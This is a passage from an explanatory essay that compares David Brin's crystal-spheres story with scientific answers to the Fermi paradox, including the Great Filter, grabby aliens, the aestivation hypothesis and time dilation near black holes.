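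If the hard step is still ahead, Hanson thinks we should fear for our future, and he names nuclear war and ecological collapse as things that might stop us. He concludes that evidence of alien life would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to get this far, the more likely it is that the hard step is still to come. Shells could prevent expansion almost everywhere without any species dying out, even if life and intelligence were common. The comet war is terrible, but humans survive it, as the Nataral survived theirs. Hanson would not call this optimism, because he uses that word only for a real chance that our descendants will spread through the universe.

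The ages of other planets raise a difficulty that Brin could not have known about in 1984. Both of Ćirković's papers rely on calculations that Charles Lineweaver published in 2001, which give Earth-like planets a median age of 6.4 billion years, almost two billion more than Earth's. If other worlds needed about as long as Earth did to produce a starfaring species, more than half the shells should have broken by now. In the story, more than one species has searched for ages, but only seven worlds are known to be open. Starfarers must therefore be extremely rare for some other reason, as the Nataral themselves concluded. But if they are that rare, the silence is much less surprising even without the shells.

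### Looking for the Sun's shell

The Lightspeed text gives two clues to a shell's distance from its star: Charon's position and the *Pelenor*'s stop at two light-days. Together they put the shell between 300 and 490 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun) from the star.

No spacecraft has travelled that far. Voyager 1, the most distant, passed one light-day from Earth, about 173 AU, on November 18, 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Voyager 1 Reaches New Milestone* (2026). That took 49 years, so it should reach two light-days in the mid-2070s. Its power is likely to run too low for radio contact around 2029, so any later collision would probably go undetected.

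Voyager 1, which carries a recorded greeting to aliens, is also a problem for the plot. It would have reached the Sun's shell before the *Seeker* breaks it in the twenty-second century. Perhaps the probe is too small and slow to break the shell, since the *Seeker* is an asteroid hundreds of miles across and moves more than 170 times as fast.

Natural objects already cross this region. NASA estimates that the Oort Cloud extends from about 1,000 to about 100,000 AU, so all of the real cloud lies beyond the shell, although Brin puts his comets inside it. Astronomers infer that the cloud exists from comets that fall towards the Sun from those distances, and these must all pass 350 AU on the way in. Sedna, an icy body discovered in 2003, travels out to more than twice that distance and back on each orbit.

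Real comets also vary widely in size, unlike the uniform ones that puzzle the *Seeker*'s crew. Brin wrote the story before spacecraft took the first close-up photographs of a comet's solid nucleus, that of Halley's Comet, in 1986. It is about 15 kilometres long. Some comets are less than one kilometre across, while Hale-Bopp is about 60 and Bernardinelli-Bernstein is more than 100, so the largest have over a million times the volume of the smallest. The story's "a few miles" is a fair guess for an ordinary comet.

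Astronomers have also found three objects that came from other stars: 'Oumuamua in 2017, which had no visible tail, and the comets Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025. All three were moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold, so they must have entered from outside. They would have had to cross Brin's shell whatever its size, so making it larger would not solve the problem.

The shells might let natural rock and ice through, since everything that a shell destroys in the story is artificial. Such objects would then not be evidence against the shells. But a shell would have to distinguish ships from rocks, in addition to distinguishing messages from starlight, and the *Seeker* was itself an asteroid with people living inside.

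### Whether anything needs explaining

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the silence needs no special mechanism. In their view, the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses in the Drake equation as if each were certain. In their invented example, the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars should then have about a hundred civilizations, and an empty one is practically impossible. But if each factor varies over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

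The real uncertainties are much larger, above all in how often chemistry produces life. Sandberg and colleagues let this rate vary with a standard deviation of fifty powers of ten, centred generously on one origin of life per habitable planet. The average number of civilizations per galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32, because a minority of scenarios with very many civilizations pulls up the average. Before considering the silence, they find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Taking it into account raises this to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on which evidence they use. The absence of settlement has by far the largest effect.

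They also consider the possibility that we systematically fail to detect aliens, as we would if the shells existed. If we were sure of such a failure, the silence would not be evidence either way, and the chance of being alone would stay at 52 percent. Believing in the shells therefore gives us no reason to think anyone is out there.

The weak point is the enormous range of estimates for how likely life is to begin, which can produce the result almost by itself. Ćirković objected in 2009 to arguments that make life astronomically improbable, because a creationist could reply that a miracle was more likely. Sandberg and colleagues claim only that nobody knows enough to rule out such a low probability, which is harder to dispute.

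Joshua's contemporaries could not have answered the question this way, because their telescopes had found signs of life around nearby suns, which removed the largest uncertainty in the calculation. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, but they accept that this would no longer follow if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten. Finding life that had started independently on a few nearby planets would remove much of that uncertainty, and the silence would then be much harder to explain without some barrier to expansion.

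## Later proposals built on the same ideas, 1984 to 2026

Since 1984, scientists and novelists have proposed several answers to the Fermi paradox that resemble parts of Brin's story. The resemblance does not prove that Brin influenced them, because anyone who asks what could keep a crowded galaxy quiet may arrive at the same ideas.

### Barriers and false skies

In Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992), a dark sphere suddenly encloses the solar system and blots out the stars. In Robert Charles Wilson's *Spin* (2005), a membrane encloses only Earth, and a hundred million years pass outside for every year inside. *Spin* therefore combines Brin's barrier with his slowed time.

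The scientific version is the planetarium hypothesis, in which the false sky is a simulation. Baxter (2001), in *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, used quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate how much energy such a simulation would take. He rated the builders on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they command. A Type III culture, with roughly the resources of a galaxy, could run a perfect simulation of a world containing our present civilization. But if humans spread out over about 100 light-years and stayed in touch, a perfect simulation of their surroundings would exceed the capacity of any conceivable machine.

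Settling other stars could test this idea. At the *Seeker*'s speed of one percent of the speed of light, ships from Earth would need about 5,000 years to reach the edges of a region 100 light-years across. The builders could save energy with a cruder simulation, but then travellers might notice the flaws sooner. Unlike Brin's shells, which a single ship breaks, a good planetarium might keep working until its inhabitants had settled many stars.

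### The first to expand

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, makes much the same argument as Joshua does at the obelisk, except that no shells stop the first species that expands. His definition of life requires growth but not intelligence, and growth eventually pushes a successful form of life off its planet. The first to reach the stars then destroys its competitors, probably without noticing, as a construction crew destroys an anthill. It might be a biological species, or a rogue AI that fills a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself.

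One such case is enough, so the proposal passes Brin's test of non-exclusiveness. Berezin argues that Earth is intact because we are the first, and only the first could be here to wonder about it. He calls this future worse than extinction, since humans would destroy everyone else. But he doesn't say how large a region we are first in, or why the first species should appear now rather than five billion years ago. He also has to assume that nothing usually stops a detectable species from spreading through space.

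Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give numbers for both the region and the date in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls and gives up that space only to another grabby civilization. No new grabby civilization can arise inside the territory of an existing one.

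Their model is meant to solve a puzzle about our place in time. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that evolution must pass several "hard steps" on the way from dead matter to a species like ours, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Cancer researchers had used the same rule since 1953, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous.

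About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer, so most civilizations ought to appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless advanced life requires fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Their explanation is that most of the latecomers will never exist. If grabby civilizations are going to fill the universe soon, a species can evolve under an empty sky only before they arrive. This sets a deadline, and among the species that meet it, humans are not unusually early. The model has three parameters:

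| Parameter | What it describes | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate | how often grabby civilizations arise | our own date, taken as a typical date of origin |
| Power (n) | how steeply the chance of an origin rises with time | the number of hard steps in Earth's history, with 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range |
| Speed | how fast the civilizations expand | the lack of visibly altered regions in our sky |

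The estimate of n relies on the fact that, on a planet where all the hard steps happen to succeed, each takes the same time on average, however improbable it was. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. Dividing Earth's habitable period of 5.4 billion years into intervals of 0.4 billion years gives about twelve steps, while using intervals of 1.1 billion years gives about four.

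Any expansion by grabby civilizations must be fast, because we see no sign of it. If they expanded slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we should see large altered regions. Above about three quarters of the speed of light, the frontier follows so closely behind its own light that it has already overrun most places from which it could be seen, a selection effect that would explain why we see nothing.

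Our date counts as evidence even if humans never become grabby. Hanson and colleagues compare this to estimating a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and could meet our descendants in 200 million to two billion years. Joshua guesses that the galaxy will be busy in a billion years or more, which overlaps with that range.

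The model also implies that we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand civilizations become grabby. Odds that low would be discouraging for anyone who hopes that humans will spread through space.

### Whether humans are early

The shells in Brin's story remove the deadline, so later species can still arise, and they should far outnumber the early ones. Humans would then again be among the first only by luck.

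Brin's badstars make this luck easier to accept. In the story, red dwarfs have no habitable planets, which rules out the longest-lived stars. If life has only about ten billion years, the lifetime of a sunlike star, six hard steps would still put us in roughly the first 11 percent of civilizations.

The astronomer David Kipping used statistics to reach a similar rule. In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), he started from two facts: we live in the first 0.1 percent of the era of stars, and we orbit a yellow star although most stars are red dwarfs. He found that these facts are about 1,600 times more probable if the smallest stars produce no observers than if we are just lucky. He also tested a universe-wide cut-off date for new observers, which grabby aliens might cause. By his figures, a cut-off makes the facts only about 23 times more probable than luck does, because it can explain our date but not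 our star. He left out the hard steps, which would make our date more surprising and a cut-off more useful as an explanation.

The main criticism of the grabby model concerns its assumption of hard steps, which Mills and colleagues challenged in 2025. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the alternative as a model without hard steps, drawn from the history of Earth's geology and life. If that model is right, n can't be found by counting steps in Earth's past, and much of the case for a deadline also fails.

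Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, thinks the dispute has blunted the force of the grabby model, and offers a simpler one that does without hard steps. It has a different set of three parameters: how often a galaxy gives rise to a self-spreading "infection", such as replicating probes, how fast the infection travels, and when the earliest one could start. In a universe that was not expanding, the fraction of galaxies infected after a time T would be:

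f = 1 − exp[−λT − (π/3) g λ u³ T⁴]

λ is the rate at which each galaxy starts infections, g is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and u is the speed at which infections spread. The first term in the brackets covers infections that start in the galaxy itself, and the second covers those that arrive from elsewhere. The second term grows as the fourth power of time because existing waves keep expanding while new ones start.

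The full calculation allows for the expansion of the universe, which limits how far the waves spread. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be infected by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever started an infection. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

As with the shells, our existence alone tells us little about how full the universe is, since even one 99.9 percent full would have gaps for observers like us. Kipping therefore adds the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. Universes where infections almost never start probably have little intelligent life, while those where they start frequently have no room left for it. The assumption gives the most weight to a universe about 63 percent full. Kipping notes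 that the theory behind this reasoning is far from settled.

Without infections, the same assumption would favour a crowded universe, which seems to contradict the Great Silence. Kipping concludes that something must be suppressing observers, with infections as one candidate. Shells would also resolve the apparent contradiction, because the universe could then be full of observers who cannot see one another.

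Another objection to the grabby model is that expansion might not be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread while leaving only faint signs, so a search for alien artifacts on the Moon might find what surveys for galaxy-sized engineering would miss. Hanson and colleagues had also considered subtle changes. If alien regions look only slightly different from the rest of space and grow more slowly, astronomers should be able to find their borders as long circular arcs in the sky.

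### Sleeping until the universe cools

The older races in Brin's story are waiting for other intelligent species to join them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that real aliens might also be waiting, but for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The proposal depends on how much energy computing takes. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but they still have to correct errors, and each correction erases information. The radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, a hundred times the present age of the universe, it will have cooled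 to its final temperature, less than 10⁻²⁹ degrees above absolute zero. The same store of energy could then power about 10³⁰ times as much computing.

More computing helps with almost any goal, so Sandberg and colleagues argue that a patient civilization should secure its territory early and then sleep. The civilization has to be much older than ours, agree on the plan, be able to defend its territory and stay nearly invisible while it sleeps. One testable consequence is that astronomers should find something damping the natural processes that waste resources, since the sleepers would want to save those resources for later.

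Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a flaw in the hypothesis's physics. A computer that erases a bit has to put the resulting disorder, or entropy, somewhere, but not necessarily into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of hot objects near cold ones. An engine running between them can erase bits while their temperatures even out, and waiting does not increase the number of bits it can erase.

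A civilization benefits from sleeping only once it has taken over all the matter within reach and used up every such difference. Even if all its matter were equally warm, it could trap some of the background radiation in a box and use it as a new cold reservoir. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that a falling temperature gives aliens one more reason to seize as much of the universe as they can, which would make them look more like grabby civilizations than sleeping ones.

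The objection does not affect Brin's ending, because his races are not trying to save energy. Their difficulty is with the black hole.

### A billion years beside a black hole

Races waiting inside the event horizon, where Brin first puts them, could never come back. If the hole did not rotate and had the mass of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, anything that crossed the horizon would also reach the hole's centre and be destroyed within about 67 seconds by its own clock.

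The races would have to stay outside the hole, most simply by hovering on engines. At a distance r from the centre of a non-rotating hole, a hovering clock runs slow by a factor of 1/√(1 − R/r), where R is the radius of the horizon. For a factor of 100, r can be only 0.01 percent larger than R. Holding that position at Sagittarius A* would take an acceleration of about 36 million times Earth's gravity. A larger hole would require less acceleration, but reducing it to Earth's gravity would take a hole with the mass of about 150 trillion Suns, far more than the whole Milky Way.

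In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) rule out hovering for living things and consider orbits instead, since a body in orbit is in free fall and feels no weight. Stable orbits around a non-rotating black hole slow time by a factor of at most about 1.4. Unstable orbits can be closer in, almost at the photon radius, where light can travel in a circle, and the slowing increases without limit as they approach that radius.

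Tides set the practical limit, because gravity pulls unequally on different parts of the body. Reiss and Feng allow a difference of a tenth of Earth's gravity across two metres, which means time could be slowed by a factor of around 100 at Sagittarius A*. A billion-year wait would still last ten million years aboard, about thirty times as long as our species has existed. The same formula gives a much larger factor for M87*, the black hole of 6.5 billion solar masses in the galaxy M87.

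| Position | Slowing factor | Time aboard during a billion years outside |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering at Sagittarius A* | 100 | 10 million years |
| Unstable orbit at Sagittarius A* | about 100 | 10 million years |
| Miller's planet in the film *Interstellar* | about 60,000 | 17,000 years |
| Unstable orbit at M87* | about 120,000 | 8,500 years |

Miller's planet has a stable orbit, but only because its black hole spins within one part in 100 trillion of the maximum rate, which Reiss and Feng consider highly unrealistic. A ship in one of the unstable orbits would need constant steering. At Sagittarius A*, any small error nearly triples every 78 seconds by a distant clock, or in less than a second by the ship's own. A ship there with a cross-section of 1,000 square metres would also need at least 45 trillion watts to push through the gas, several times what humanity now uses, and perhaps a million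 times more. Brin's races could shorten their wait to thousands of years at a large enough black hole, but they would have to hold a dangerous orbit the whole time.

Reiss and Feng are interested in exploration rather than waiting. A traveller to a distant star at nearly the speed of light may return to find that everyone at home died long ago. If the whole civilization lives in slowed time, travellers and their families age at similar rates. Reiss and Feng find it surprising that nobody had studied moving a civilization into slowed time in detail. Brin had imagined such a move in fiction 41 years earlier, but they do not mention the story. For the idea of hibernating near a horizon, they cite the physicist Freeman Dyson and the philosopher Clément Vidal, but no fiction. They cite Brin only for the 1983 review, on hiding from hostile civilizations.

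They expect a civilization living in slowed time to hide from newcomers, because it would have little warning of danger. To a ship with a slowing factor of 10,000, human history from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes would seem to take about a year. In Brin's story, the Nataral instead reveal themselves to newcomers.

### Brin's later views

Brin has kept collecting explanations of the silence. He counted about seventy at the time of the 1983 review and thinks people have added another thirty or forty since. He prefers the "water worlds" hypothesis and does not argue that the crystal spheres are real.

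Brin suspects that Earth has an unusual amount of dry land because it orbits near the inner edge of the zone where a planet can keep liquid water. Most planets with life may be covered almost entirely by ocean. Intelligence could evolve there, as it did in dolphins, but an animal without hands or fire would find it very hard to build a radio or a starship. Hanson and colleagues also think ocean worlds are common, but they list them among the places where advanced life might arise.

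The hypothesis does well on non-exclusiveness, since fire does not burn under water regardless of what a species wants. But it requires Earth to be unusually dry for a living planet, and astronomers have not yet measured how much land similar planets around other stars have. If Brin is right, human explorers would find many living worlds, some with intelligent inhabitants, but few or no other species with spaceships.
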